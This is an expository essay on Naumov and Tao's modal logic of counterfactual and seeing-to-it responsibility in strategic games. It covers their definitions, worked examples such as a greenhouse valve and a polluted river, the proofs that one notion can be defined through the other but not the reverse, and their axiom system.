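# Counterfactual and Seeing-to-It Responsibility in the Work of Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao

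## The question, the 2021 paper and its model of a game

Counterfactual responsibility and seeing-to-it responsibility are two notions from formal logic of when an agent is responsible for something that has happened. Roughly, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if she could have prevented it, and responsible for seeing to it if she made it certain. Both ideas have long histories. In their 2021 conference paper *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao put them into one mathematical model and asked whether either can be defined through the other. They found that counterfactual responsibility can be defined through seeing-to-it responsibility, but not the reverse.

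A shooting in California in July 2018 shows why one might want both notions of responsibility. A four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested the girl's grandfather on two charges: possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, and endangering a child. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, read the charges as resting on different grounds. By having a gun at all, the grandfather made it certain that he was breaking the law. He is faulted for the girl's death because he could have locked the gun away and did not, even though nothing he did made her death certain.

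### "She could have prevented it"

The first ground is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, under which nobody is morally responsible for an act unless another course was open to them. People appeal to this principle whenever they plead that they had no choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate over free will and determinism usually took it for granted until about fifty years ago.

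Frankfurt (1969) named and stated the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, where he called it "false" and offered a counterexample. In it, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to force him, by threat, hypnosis or tampering with his brain, if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt held that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because the missing alternative played no part in leading him to act.

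Naumov and Tao acknowledge that the principle has exceptions and treat it as a starting point, a much milder verdict than Frankfurt's. The original principle makes having had an alternative necessary for responsibility, but not sufficient. Naumov and Tao instead give a full definition, under which a person is responsible for a true statement if they had a chance to prevent it. They also extend the principle from what a person has done, which was Frankfurt's subject, to any statement that has come true, including statements about what other people did. Frankfurt's case shows that someone may be responsible without having had an alternative. This counts against treating "could have prevented it" as the whole of responsibility, but Naumov and Tao do not treat it that way, so the case does not refute their definition.

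### "She made it certain"

The second ground comes from STIT logic, whose name abbreviates "sees to it that". Its central operator takes an agent and a sentence and yields a new sentence, such as "Ruth sees to it that the door is shut". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traced the idea of such a logic to Anselm of Canterbury around 1100 and credited Brian Chellas with the first explicit semantics for it, in 1969. Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the "stit" form in 1988. They argued that any sentence may follow "sees to it that", and that a sentence describes an agent doing something exactly when one can paraphrase it in this form.

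STIT logicians picture time as a tree. Each moment has a single past and a branching future, and a complete path through the tree is a history. An agent's possible choices at a moment sort the histories still open into groups. By acting, she settles which group the actual history belongs to, but she cannot pick out a single history. On the simplest reading, she sees to it that Q if Q holds on every history in the group she has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) calls this the positive condition, and it calls the operator that uses only this condition the Chellas stit.

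Taken alone, the positive condition implies that every agent, whatever she does, sees to it that two plus two equals four, because this is true on every history. That may be harmless in a logic of action, but it is unacceptable in an account of responsibility. A negative condition solves the problem by requiring that Q fail on at least one history still open at the moment of choice. John Horty and Nuel Belnap studied the operator with both conditions in *The deliberative stit* (1995), and Naumov and Tao build their second form of responsibility on it.

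The 2021 paper attributes the unrestricted reading, including for arithmetic, to STIT logic as such. This is too broad, because the operator that Belnap presented in 1991 already had a negative condition. Unlike the deliberative operator, Belnap's relates a present fact to the earlier choice that guaranteed it. Naumov and Tao's later article attributes the unrestricted reading only to "many works" in the field.

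### The authors and the sequence of papers

In 2021 Naumov was at King's College and Tao at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania. Naumov later moved to the University of Southampton.

Naumov and Tao began with counterfactual responsibility. Their *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019, gave a logic for the statement that a group of agents could have prevented an outcome. In 2020 they extended this work to security games and, in *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness*, added agents' knowledge. None of these papers gives a logic of making an outcome certain, though the 2018 paper cited existing work on that in the STIT tradition. The 2021 paper compared the two forms of responsibility, and *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) expanded it into a journal article with axioms. Qi Shi and Naumov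 have since studied outcomes for which no one is responsible.

In the 2021 paper, an agent who could have prevented an outcome is "blamable" for it, written B_a. The 2023 paper has the same definition, but the term is "counterfactually responsible" and the symbol is CF_a. The later term is used from here on because it fits the definition better, which also covers outcomes that aren't bad, such as a birthday party.

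### The model in words

Naumov and Tao work with strategic games. In a strategic game, all agents act once, at the same time, and their actions together determine which outcomes are possible.

In a game with a single agent, Nora looks after a greenhouse. Water flows from a tank to a flower bed through a valve, which she can open or leave shut. The tank is either full or empty, and she cannot tell which. The valve is old, so opening it sometimes releases no water even when the tank is full.

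| | Nora opens the valve | Nora leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Tank full | bed wet, or bed dry | bed dry |
| Tank empty | bed dry | bed dry |

The two rows are the initial states, the ways things may stand before anyone acts. The model represents Nora's ignorance of the tank as a relation between these states, which she cannot tell apart. An agent who had looked into the tank would have a different relation on the same two states. The columns are Nora's actions, which include leaving the valve shut, since doing nothing counts as an action. With more agents, each column would stand for an action profile, which lists one action for each agent. Two gardeners with two options each would give four profiles.

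Naumov and Tao require that an agent have the same actions in any two states she cannot tell apart. Suppose Nora could open the valve only when the tank was full. Then either she would know from her options that the tank was full, or she would have an option she didn't know about. The requirement rules out both. This matters for responsibility because telling someone she could have done something is a weak reproach if she had no idea it was possible.

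One cell of the table holds two outcomes. The model allows this because agents' actions often do not determine a single outcome. In the game of the careless grandfather, likewise, an exposed gun may or may not lead to a death. Naumov and Tao mention two other ways to get the same effect. One is to add an extra agent, whom they call Goddess, whose simultaneous action settles what the others leave open. The other is to have Goddess act first and in secret, which makes her choice part of the initial state. They regard all three methods as equivalent and prefer multiple outcomes because this simplifies a later proof. Although they do not mention it, this choice also suits a theory of responsibility because it avoids treating chance as an agent, so the question of whether Goddess is to blame does not arise.

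A play is one complete way for the game to go, made up of an initial state, an action profile and an outcome. Nora's game has five plays, one for each outcome entered in the table. The list of allowed plays contains all the rules of the game, and the model's only restriction on it is that every action profile in every initial state must lead to at least one outcome. Belnap's trees obey a matching rule, called "Something Happens", which requires that some history remain however the agents combine their choices.

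The 2018 model had no such restriction, so it allowed an action to end the game with no outcome. Such an action would count as preventing everything, since no play containing it would make any statement true. An agent who could take it would then be blamable even for two plus two equalling four. By 2023 Naumov and Tao were asking whether stopping the game should count as preventing a bad event, as bringing one about, or as an apocalypse worse than either. They excluded the possibility of stopping the game rather than choose.

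### The model in symbols

Fix a set A of agents. A game then has six components:

- I, a set of initial states, with typical members α and α′;
- for each agent a, an equivalence relation ∼_a on I, where α ∼_a α′ means that a cannot tell α from α′;
- for each agent a and state α, a nonempty set Δ_a^α of actions, with Δ_a^α = Δ_a^α′ whenever α ∼_a α′;
- Ω, a set of outcomes;
- P, a set of plays (α, δ, ω), where α is an initial state, δ is an action profile that gives each agent a an action δ(a) from Δ_a^α, and ω is an outcome, such that every α and every profile δ in α have at least one ω with (α, δ, ω) in P;
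- π, a function that assigns to each basic statement p the set π(p) of plays at which p is true.

In Nora's game, I = {full, empty}, and Nora cannot distinguish the two states (full ∼ empty). Her actions in both states are open and shut. The set of outcomes is Ω = {wet, dry}, and the set of plays P consists of (full, open, wet), (full, open, dry), (full, shut, dry), (empty, open, dry) and (empty, shut, dry).

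Each agent must choose one action from a set, and Naumov and Tao represent free will by requiring that set to be nonempty. This is a weak notion of freedom, since a set with only one action meets the requirement.

The last component makes basic statements true or false of plays, whereas logicians who work with models of this kind usually make them true or false of states. A single letter p may therefore stand for "Nora opened the valve and the bed stayed dry", which mentions both an action and an outcome. Compound formulas are also true or false of plays. This is needed to express responsibility because, as Naumov and Tao point out, whether an agent has seen to something depends on more than the outcome. In Nora's game, the plays (full, shut, dry) and (full, open, dry) have the same initial state and outcome, but only in the first did Nora make sure that the bed would stay dry. In the second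 she tried to water it and the valve failed.

The initial state matters too. With a gauge, Nora can read the level of the tank. If she leaves the valve shut when the tank is full, she ensures that the bed stays dry when it could have become wet. If she leaves it shut when the tank is empty, her action and the outcome are the same, but she knew the bed would stay dry whatever she did. The outcome matters because nobody can be responsible for the bed being dry if it is wet. Responsibility therefore depends on all three parts of the play.

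### What an agent knows, and when

Responsibility depends on knowledge as well as power. Naumov and Tao cite Aristotle, who held that people can be blamed only for voluntary acts, done with knowledge of the circumstances, and the criminal law principle that a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. An agent's knowledge changes during a game, so they distinguish three stages.

*Ex ante* knowledge is what an agent knows before acting. Nora, again without her gauge, does not know ex ante that the bed will stay dry, because the tank may be full and she may open the valve. *Interim* knowledge is what she knows at the moment of acting, when her action is settled. She knows interim that the bed will stay dry if she is leaving the valve shut, because then it doesn't matter whether the tank is full, but not if she is opening the valve. *Ex post* knowledge is what she knows once she can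 see the result. If the bed is wet, she learns that the tank was full. If she opened the valve and the bed stayed dry, she still cannot tell whether the tank was empty or the valve was stuck.

To speak about knowledge inside the logic one needs modalities. A modality is an operator that turns a statement into another statement, here one about an agent. From "the bed is dry" the modality K_a makes "agent a knows ex ante that the bed is dry". Its truth condition runs over plays:

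- K_a φ is true at (α, δ, ω) if φ is true at every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_a α′.

All actions vary here, including a's own. So K_a φ is a strong claim: as far as a can tell before acting, φ will be true no matter what anyone does. The interim modality IK_a holds a's action fixed:

- IK_a φ is true at (α, δ, ω) if φ is true at every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_a α′ and δ′(a) = δ(a).

If φ is "the bed is dry", then K_Nora φ is false at all five plays, because Nora cannot exclude (full, open, wet). IK_Nora φ is true at the two plays in which she leaves the valve shut and false at the other three. Modelling ex post knowledge would need another relation, between outcomes an agent cannot tell apart. Naumov and Tao leave out ex post knowledge as irrelevant to responsibility, because what an agent discovers afterwards does not change what she knowingly did.

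Some earlier logics did not separate the stages. Jan Broersen's epistemic version of STIT, published in 2011, has a single knowledge operator, and Naumov and Tao object that nothing in his models ties what an agent knows to what she does. The operator could therefore represent any of the three kinds of knowledge, or even a fortune-teller's knowledge of the future. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor had already drawn the distinction in a STIT logic of 2014. That logic also includes a notion of "active" responsibility, which Naumov and Tao identify with their own seeing-to-it.

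The formal language of the 2023 article has three modalities for each agent a: K_a for ex ante knowledge, ST_a for seeing-to-it responsibility and CF_a for counterfactual responsibility. Applying any of them to a statement gives another statement that is true or false of plays, so the modalities can be nested. For example, K_a CF_b φ means that agent a knows in advance that agent b will be counterfactually responsible for φ.

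## The two definitions and how they judge particular cases

Naumov and Tao use two games to show how the two forms of responsibility differ. In each game, a mother and a father try to keep their baby from crying. The mother can choose m1, m2 or m3, and the father can choose d1, d2 or d3. In both games she chooses m2, he chooses d3, and the baby cries.

In one game, the baby may or may not cry when the mother chooses m2 and the father chooses d3. If the baby cries, the mother is counterfactually responsible because she could have prevented it by choosing m1. She has not seen to it, because the baby might have stayed quiet even though she chose m2. In the other game, m2 makes the baby cry whatever the father does. The mother has no action that guarantees quiet, so she is not counterfactually responsible for the crying. But if she chooses m2, she has seen to it, because the baby might have stayed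 quiet had she chosen m3.

### The definitions

These games have no hidden facts. When agents lack information, each definition also needs a condition on what they know. Take a play (α, δ, ω), an agent a and a statement φ. Agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ, written CF_a φ, if

- φ is true at (α, δ, ω), and
- a has an action d such that φ is false at every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_a α′ and δ′(a) = d.

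Agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ has come true and a had an action that a knew would prevent it. The same action d must work in every initial state that a cannot tell from the actual one. Suppose an alarm has two buttons, and Nora knows that only one of them silences it but doesn't know which. If she presses the wrong button, she is not counterfactually responsible for the noise, because there was no particular action that she knew would stop it.

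Agent a sees to φ, written ST_a φ, if

- φ is true at every play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_a α′ and δ′(a) = δ(a), and
- φ is false at some play (α′, δ′, ω′) with α ∼_a α′.

In words, a knows when acting that the action guarantees φ, and a did not know beforehand that φ was unavoidable. The requirement about unavoidability is the negative condition. Both definitions can also be written with the two knowledge modalities:

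- CF_a φ = φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬IK_a ¬φ
- ST_a φ = IK_a φ ∧ ¬K_a φ

The formula for CF_a seems roundabout because it requires that, before acting, a could not rule out having a choice that a would know to prevent φ. This amounts to requiring that a had such a choice.

In the greenhouse, if Nora opens the valve and the bed gets wet, she is counterfactually responsible for the wet bed, because leaving the valve shut would certainly have kept it dry. She has not seen to it that the bed is wet, because the valve might have stuck. If she leaves the valve shut, she sees to it that the bed stays dry, but she is not counterfactually responsible for the dry bed, because nothing she could have done was certain to wet it.

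Counterfactual responsibility can depend on luck. In the game where m1 would have kept the baby quiet, the mother is counterfactually responsible after m2 and d3 only if the baby actually cries. Seeing-to-it responsibility depends only on the agent's information and action, so once those are fixed, neither chance nor the other players can change whether the agent is responsible.

### Two companies and a river

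Naumov and Tao use a test case from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. It takes k kilograms to kill them. Each company could have chosen not to dump, and for now both know k.

| k | Counterfactually responsible for the deaths | Sees to the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | A and B | neither |
| 80 | A | A |
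| 50 | neither | A and B |

At a threshold of 120, the fish die only if both companies dump, so either company can save them by not dumping, but neither can kill them alone. At 80, A's load is enough by itself and B's is not, so A alone determines whether the fish die. At 50, either load is enough, so each company can ensure the deaths by dumping, but neither can prevent them, because the other may dump.

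The words "may dump" matter because the definition requires an action that prevents the deaths whatever the other company does. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that many writers on the subject interpret "could have done otherwise" in this way. Suppose that k is 50 and only A dumps. The fish would have lived if A had held back, but A is not counterfactually responsible, because B could have dumped instead, although A still sees to the deaths.

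A rival definition holds the other agents' actions fixed. It goes back to *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014), which defined an "active" responsibility that matches ST_a and a "passive" one. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) explains that the passive kind is the counterfactual notion. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) adapted both kinds to planning. In its version, an agent is passively responsible for an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had the agent acted differently and everyone else acted as they did. If A alone dumps at k = 50, A is passively responsible.

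Parker, Grandi and Lorini also warn that when an outcome has more causes than it needs, there may be no agent who is actively or passively responsible for it. If three companies dump and any two loads are enough to cause the deaths, no single company guarantees the deaths, and none could have averted them given what the others did. They therefore add "contributive" responsibility, which an agent has if it belongs to some group whose actions together guarantee the outcome, and the actions of the rest of that group would not guarantee it alone. All three companies are responsible in this sense. In Halpern's case, A and B are both responsible when the threshold is 120, only A is when it is 80, and both are when it is 50. At each threshold, these are the same companies that are responsible under at least one of Naumov and Tao's two definitions.

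### When a company does not know the threshold

Now suppose the true threshold is 80 and both companies dump as before. If A knew this, it would be responsible in both senses. Naumov and Tao show that A loses one of the two forms of responsibility, depending on which false possibility it cannot rule out.

Suppose A cannot tell whether the threshold is 80 or 120. A does not know that dumping guarantees the fish's death, because as far as A knows they could survive A's load if B holds back. A has therefore not seen to their death. But A is counterfactually responsible for it, because A knows that holding back its own load would save the fish at either threshold.

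Suppose instead that A cannot tell whether the threshold is 80 or 50 kilograms. A's 100 kilograms are lethal either way, so A knows that dumping will kill the fish. It also knows that they might live if nobody dumps. A therefore sees to their death. But A is not counterfactually responsible, because it did not know that holding back would save the fish. Holding back would in fact have saved them, but at a threshold of 50, B could have killed them by itself.

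By the same reasoning, a company that could not tell any of the three thresholds apart would be responsible in neither sense, because the threshold might be 120, making dumping harmless, or 50, making holding back useless. This is awkward, since a company could escape responsibility by deliberately not finding out. The law can treat such conduct as negligence, which Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, lists among the grades of guilty mind in American law. A negligent person was unaware of the consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware of them. Naumov and Tao's definitions depend only on what an agent knows, not on what the agent should have known.

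### Outcomes that were going to happen anyway

The negative condition does not require an ability to prevent the outcome. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with an athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympic Games. She sees to it that she wins no gold medal, and the negative condition holds because she might have won one. She is not counterfactually responsible, because she had no strategy that guaranteed winning.

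Naumov and Tao have a similar case with several people. A salsa team can compete only if Alice and at least one of her three partners turn up, and all four stay away. Alice sees to it that the team does not compete. Her partners do not, because the absence of any one of them would not by itself keep the team out. None of the four is individually counterfactually responsible, since nobody alone could have ensured that the team competed.

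With hidden facts, the negative condition can take at least three forms. Naumov and Tao list them from weakest to strongest:

- a does not know that φ is unavoidable;
- φ is avoidable;
- a knows that φ is avoidable.

Naumov and Tao adopt the weakest condition. Their example is someone who shoots a terminally ill person without knowing that the victim is about to die anyway. Only the weakest condition implies that the shooter sees to the death. In the 2021 paper, they defend the choice as the best way to capture the "guilty mind" aspect of responsibility.

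There is a better argument for it, which they do not give. Let the victim be either dying or healthy, and let the shooter be unable to tell which. The shot is certain to kill. Without it a healthy victim lives and a dying one does not. The three conditions then give these verdicts on whether the shooter sees to the death:

| Negative condition | Victim was dying | Victim was healthy |
|---|---|---|
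| Shooter does not know that death is unavoidable | yes | yes |
| Death is avoidable | no | yes |
| Shooter knows that death is avoidable | no | no |

Under the strongest condition, a man who shoots a healthy person escapes responsibility merely because he couldn't be sure that the victim wasn't already dying. Under the middle one, his responsibility depends on the victim's health, which he knew nothing about, even though his action and state of mind are the same either way. The weakest condition avoids both results, but it lets an agent see to something that nobody could have stopped. For example, if the tank is empty and Nora, without her gauge, leaves the valve shut, she sees to it that the bed stays dry.

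Broersen had already defined two operators for deliberate action that correspond to the strongest and weakest conditions. He motivated the knowledge requirement with the example of a train passenger who unknowingly carries a deadly contagious disease. The passenger's choice of seat guarantees that a neighbour catches the disease, and the passenger could have sat elsewhere, but the passenger does not infect the neighbour deliberately.

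Naumov and Tao object to Broersen's version of the weakest condition. His formula requires the agent to know that the action guarantees φ and not to know that φ was settled. Broersen uses one knowledge operator for both parts, but Naumov and Tao argue that it must mean interim knowledge in one and *ex ante* knowledge in the other, because φ is guaranteed once the agent's action is fixed.

This overlooks the word "settled". In Broersen's logic, φ is settled only if it comes true on every choice open at that moment, including those the agent did not make. An agent can know what she is doing, and know that it guarantees φ, without knowing that φ was settled. In Naumov and Tao's own games, interim knowledge that φ was settled is equivalent to *ex ante* knowledge of φ. A single interim operator can therefore express both interim and *ex ante* knowledge.

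Their other complaint, that nothing in Broersen's models connects knowledge to action, is fairer. In a revised version of the paper, Broersen (2010) discusses three such connections but leaves them optional. Under one of them, agents can know no more about the next state than what they knowingly bring about, which would exclude the fortune-teller.

### A shooter with a hidden backup

Naumov and Tao's definitions determine whether the agent in a case like Frankfurt's is responsible, although the two do not work through such a case. In one version, a shooter kills a victim without knowing that a second gunman was in place and would certainly have killed the victim if the shooter had not fired. Players in a strategic game cannot wait to see what others do, so the second gunman's presence belongs in the initial state. The game therefore has one initial state with a second gunman and one without,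 and the shooter cannot tell them apart.

This is the game of the dying victim, described differently. The shooter sees to the death, because he knows that his shot will kill and, as far as he knows, the victim would live if he did not shoot. He is not counterfactually responsible, because the victim would have died even if he had not shot. So Frankfurt's judgement that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative holds for seeing-to-it responsibility but not for counterfactual responsibility.

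The verdicts are harder to accept in two variations of the case. If there is no backup but the shooter cannot exclude one, he is still not counterfactually responsible, although the victim would have lived if he had not fired. Hardly any murderer could exclude every such possibility, so the modeler must decide which remote possibilities to leave out, and the verdict may depend on that decision. If the shooter instead knows about the backup, he knows that the victim will die whatever he does. The negative condition then fails, so knowing that someone else is ready to kill the victim would excuse him from responsibility for the death in both senses.

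Both problems disappear if φ is the more specific statement "the shooter's bullet kills the victim" instead of "the victim dies". The shooter knows that firing makes this true and that not firing makes it false, with or without a backup, so he is responsible for it in both senses. The model allows such a statement because formulas describe whole plays. But someone has to choose the statement, and the definitions don't determine which one matters morally.

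### Billy, Suzy and the bottle

In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the flying glass. Naumov and Tao model this as a game in which each child chooses whether to throw, and any throw may fail to break the bottle. Neither child sees to the breaking, because a throw can miss. Neither is counterfactually responsible, because the other child's rock might break the bottle anyway. If the rocks never missed, the case would be like the river at k = 50, and both children would see to the breaking.

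One could object that the game treats the children alike even though only Suzy's rock broke the bottle. It does so because it records who threw and whether the bottle broke, but not which rock arrived first. If the outcomes also recorded whose rock broke the bottle, Suzy would be counterfactually responsible for "Suzy's rock broke the bottle", which she could have prevented by not throwing. Neither child would be responsible for the bottle breaking, however.

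Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, offer a way to answer the objection. They separate causal responsibility, which comes from contributing to an outcome, from strategic responsibility, which comes from the choices an agent had. Their games have several steps. To find the causes of an outcome, they identify the step in which it occurred and the smallest set of moves in that step that was enough to produce it, then trace the earlier moves on which those depended. In their version of the bottle story, Suzy's stones are small and she needs two throws, while Billy needs only one. If Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle before Billy throws, his throw is not part of the cause.

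They then show that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard does not intervene. As a group, the killers are responsible in both ways. The waiter is only causally responsible, because one of the killers would otherwise have served the drink. The guard is only strategically responsible, because he could have stopped the attempt but contributed nothing to it.

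Their strategic test for such cases keeps other agents' strategies fixed, and they leave agents' knowledge for future work, so their theorem is not directly about Naumov and Tao's definitions. But those definitions also separate causation from responsibility. Suzy causes the breaking without being responsible for it in either of Naumov and Tao's senses. A bystander who could certainly have caught any rock, and knew it, would be counterfactually responsible without having caused anything. On this view, the objection is right about causation, but Naumov and Tao were defining responsibility.

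That answer does not cover a simpler play of the same game. Suppose that Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the bottle breaks. Timing is not an issue here, and the bottle would be whole if she had not thrown. Yet Suzy has not seen to the breaking, because her rock might have missed, and she is not counterfactually responsible, because Billy might have thrown. She is responsible under Parker, Grandi and Lorini's definition of passive responsibility, which keeps Billy's actual choice fixed, and this is the more natural verdict. In Naumov and Tao's defence, Suzy did not know when she threw that Billy would hold back, so she knew of no sure way to save the bottle. But she did know that the bottle would be safer if she did not throw, and neither definition takes that into account.

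## How the two forms are logically related

The river cases showed that an agent can be responsible for an outcome in both senses, in either one alone, or in neither. Naumov and Tao also consider a firing squad. Each member who fires sees to the prisoner's death but is not counterfactually responsible, because the others might have killed the prisoner without him. If some rifles hold blanks and nobody knows which, each member is responsible in neither sense, since his shot may be harmless and holding his fire may not save the prisoner.

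Neither form implies the other, but one might still be definable through the other. Shi and Naumov compare this to the way some philosophers define knowledge as justified true belief. Counterfactual responsibility is definable through seeing-to-it if every formula containing CF has an equivalent that contains ST instead. Naumov and Tao prove that it is, and that seeing-to-it responsibility is not definable through counterfactual responsibility.

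### Counterfactual responsibility as refraining

Their Theorem 1 is that the following equivalence holds at every play of every strategic game:

CF_a φ ↔ φ ∧ ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ

An agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ exactly when φ has happened and a saw to it that she did not see to it that ¬φ.

The idea behind the formula is older than the "stit" operator. In *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright wrote that an agent forbears to do something if she can do it but does not, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* describes as inaction coupled with ability. Belnap and Perloff preferred the word "refraining" and expressed it as seeing to it that one does not see to something. Horty and Belnap observed that the two descriptions coincide for the deliberative operator, and Naumov and Tao found that they still coincide when agents lack information.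 By Theorem 1, someone is counterfactually responsible for a fire if there was a fire and she refrained from making sure that there was none.

To prove the equivalence from left to right, suppose that a is counterfactually responsible for φ. Then φ is true, and a had an action d that she knew would prevent it. Both conditions for ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ follow:

- When acting, a knows that she is not seeing to ¬φ. Her action was compatible with φ, since φ came true, so it does not guarantee ¬φ in the states she considers possible.
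- Before acting, a did not know that she would not see to ¬φ. She could have taken d, which she knew would guarantee ¬φ. Nor did she know in advance that ¬φ was unavoidable, because it turned out false. By taking d she would therefore have seen to ¬φ.

From right to left, suppose that φ is true and that a sees to it that she does not see to ¬φ. By the negative condition, she does see to ¬φ in some play that she could not exclude beforehand. Let d be her action in that play. She also has d in the actual state, because in the model an agent has the same actions in states she cannot tell apart. In every state that she cannot tell apart from the actual one, d rules out φ. So φ is true, and a had an action that she knew would prevent it.

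The negative condition is essential here. Replacing ST_a with IK_a would turn the right-hand side into φ ∧ IK_a ¬IK_a ¬φ, which is true whenever φ is, so everyone would be responsible for everything that happens.

The river gives a concrete check. Let both companies know that the threshold is 120 kilograms.

| A | B | Fish | A sees to their survival | A sees to it that it does not see to their survival | A is counterfactually responsible for their death |
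|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dumps | dumps | die | no | yes | yes |
| dumps | holds back | live | no | yes | no |
| holds back | dumps | live | yes | no | no |
| holds back | holds back | live | yes | no | no |

A refrains from saving the fish whenever it dumps, but is counterfactually responsible only when they die. At a threshold of 50, A cannot ensure that the fish survive, so dumping does not count as refraining from saving them.

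### Why the reverse definition fails

Naumov and Tao prove in Theorem 2 that ST cannot be defined through CF and K. Their proof uses two games, each with one agent, Alice, one initial state and one basic statement, p. Alice has three actions, and the games differ only in what action b does.

| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | p | p | p or not p |
| Game 2 | p | p or not p | p or not p |

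Both games contain the play in which Alice chooses b and p comes true. In game 1 she has seen to p, because b guarantees it and c might not have produced it. In game 2 she has not, because b might not have produced p. A formula equivalent to ST_Alice p would therefore have to be true at this play in game 1 and false in game 2.

No formula built from CF and K can do this, because neither operator is sensitive to which action Alice took. K_Alice ψ depends on all the plays together, so it is true at every play of a game or at none. CF_Alice ψ requires that ψ be true at the actual play and that Alice have some action that rules ψ out, but it does not matter which action she chose. Within each game, b therefore behaves like the action it copies, and without b the two games would be identical. Naumov and Tao prove this by induction on the structure of formulas, starting from p, showing that each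 formula has the same truth value in both games at every play the games share.

One game would have been enough to show that CF and K cannot express the difference between ensuring an outcome and merely ending up with it. In Nora's greenhouse, let "the bed is dry" be the only basic statement. The bed is dry in four of the five plays, and by the same reasoning every formula built from CF and K has the same truth value in all four. Yet Nora sees to it that the bed is dry only in the two plays in which she leaves the valve shut. In the other two, she opens it and no water comes.

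The two knowledge modalities help to explain the asymmetry. In the formula for seeing-to-it, IK_a φ ∧ ¬K_a φ, the interim modality applies directly to a's action. In the formula for counterfactual responsibility, φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬IK_a ¬φ, it appears only within the scope of K_a, which covers all the actions she might have taken, so her actual choice does not matter there. ST and K suffice to define interim knowledge, since IK_a φ is equivalent to K_a φ ∨ ST_a φ. CF and K do not, because they would then also suffice to define ST.

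A logician who has ST can leave out CF without losing any expressive power. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, compares this with propositional logic, where "or" and "if" can be defined using "not" and "and". Leaving out CF makes the language more economical, but it gives no reason to think that making a death certain is worse than failing to prevent one, or that a court should treat seeing-to-it as the basic form of guilt.

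### The axioms

The 2021 paper contains no logical system for ST and K, although Naumov and Tao announce one in the abstract and later list a "sound and complete" system among the main results. They leave the system to future work in their conclusion and give one principle that it would include, K_a φ → ¬ST_a φ. This principle holds for *ex ante* knowledge but would fail for interim knowledge, because an agent who sees to φ always knows φ when acting.

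The 2023 article supplies the system. It has no axioms for CF, since Theorem 1 makes CF redundant. Besides the tautologies of propositional logic, Naumov and Tao adopt seven axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_a φ → φ and ST_a φ → φ | What an agent knows or sees to is true. |
| Negative Introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | An agent who does not know something knows that she does not. |
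| Distributivity | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | An agent knows what follows from her knowledge. |
| Introspection of Responsibility | ST_a φ → ST_a ST_a φ | An agent who sees to φ also sees to it that she sees to φ. |
| Refraining | ¬ST_a φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬ST_a φ → ST_a ¬ST_a φ | An agent who does not see to φ, but had not ruled out doing so, refrains from it. |
| Dual Responsibility | ST_a φ ∧ ST_a ψ → ST_a(φ ∧ ψ) | An agent who sees to two things sees to both together. |
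| Non-Responsibility for Known | K_a φ → ¬ST_a φ | An agent does not see to what she knew was bound to happen. |

There are four rules for deriving new theorems from old ones:

- Modus Ponens: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- Necessitation: from φ, infer K_a φ. Agents know every theorem.
- Indirect Responsibility: from X → φ, infer X → K_a φ ∨ ST_a φ, where X joins a statement K_a ψ with any number of statements of the form ST_a χ. An agent sees to the consequences of what she sees to, unless she knew them beforehand.
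- Independence of Agency: from Y → ¬ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬ψₙ, infer Y → K_b₁ ¬ST_b₁ ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ K_bₙ ¬ST_bₙ ψₙ, where Y joins statements about what agents know *ex ante* and b₁, …, bₙ are different agents. If several statements cannot all be true, at least one of the agents knows that she will not see to hers.

Under the Refraining axiom, an agent who could see to something either does so or refrains. If Nora opens the valve, she does not see to it that the bed stays dry, although she could have. She therefore sees to it that she does not see to this, even if the valve sticks and the bed stays dry. The axiom is sound because what an agent sees to depends only on her information and her action, so she always knows when she is not seeing to something. Ordinary omissions are often less deliberate. A man who forgets that he could lock up his gun would hardly be said to refrain from locking it up, but the model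 excludes such forgetting because its agents are aware of all their options.

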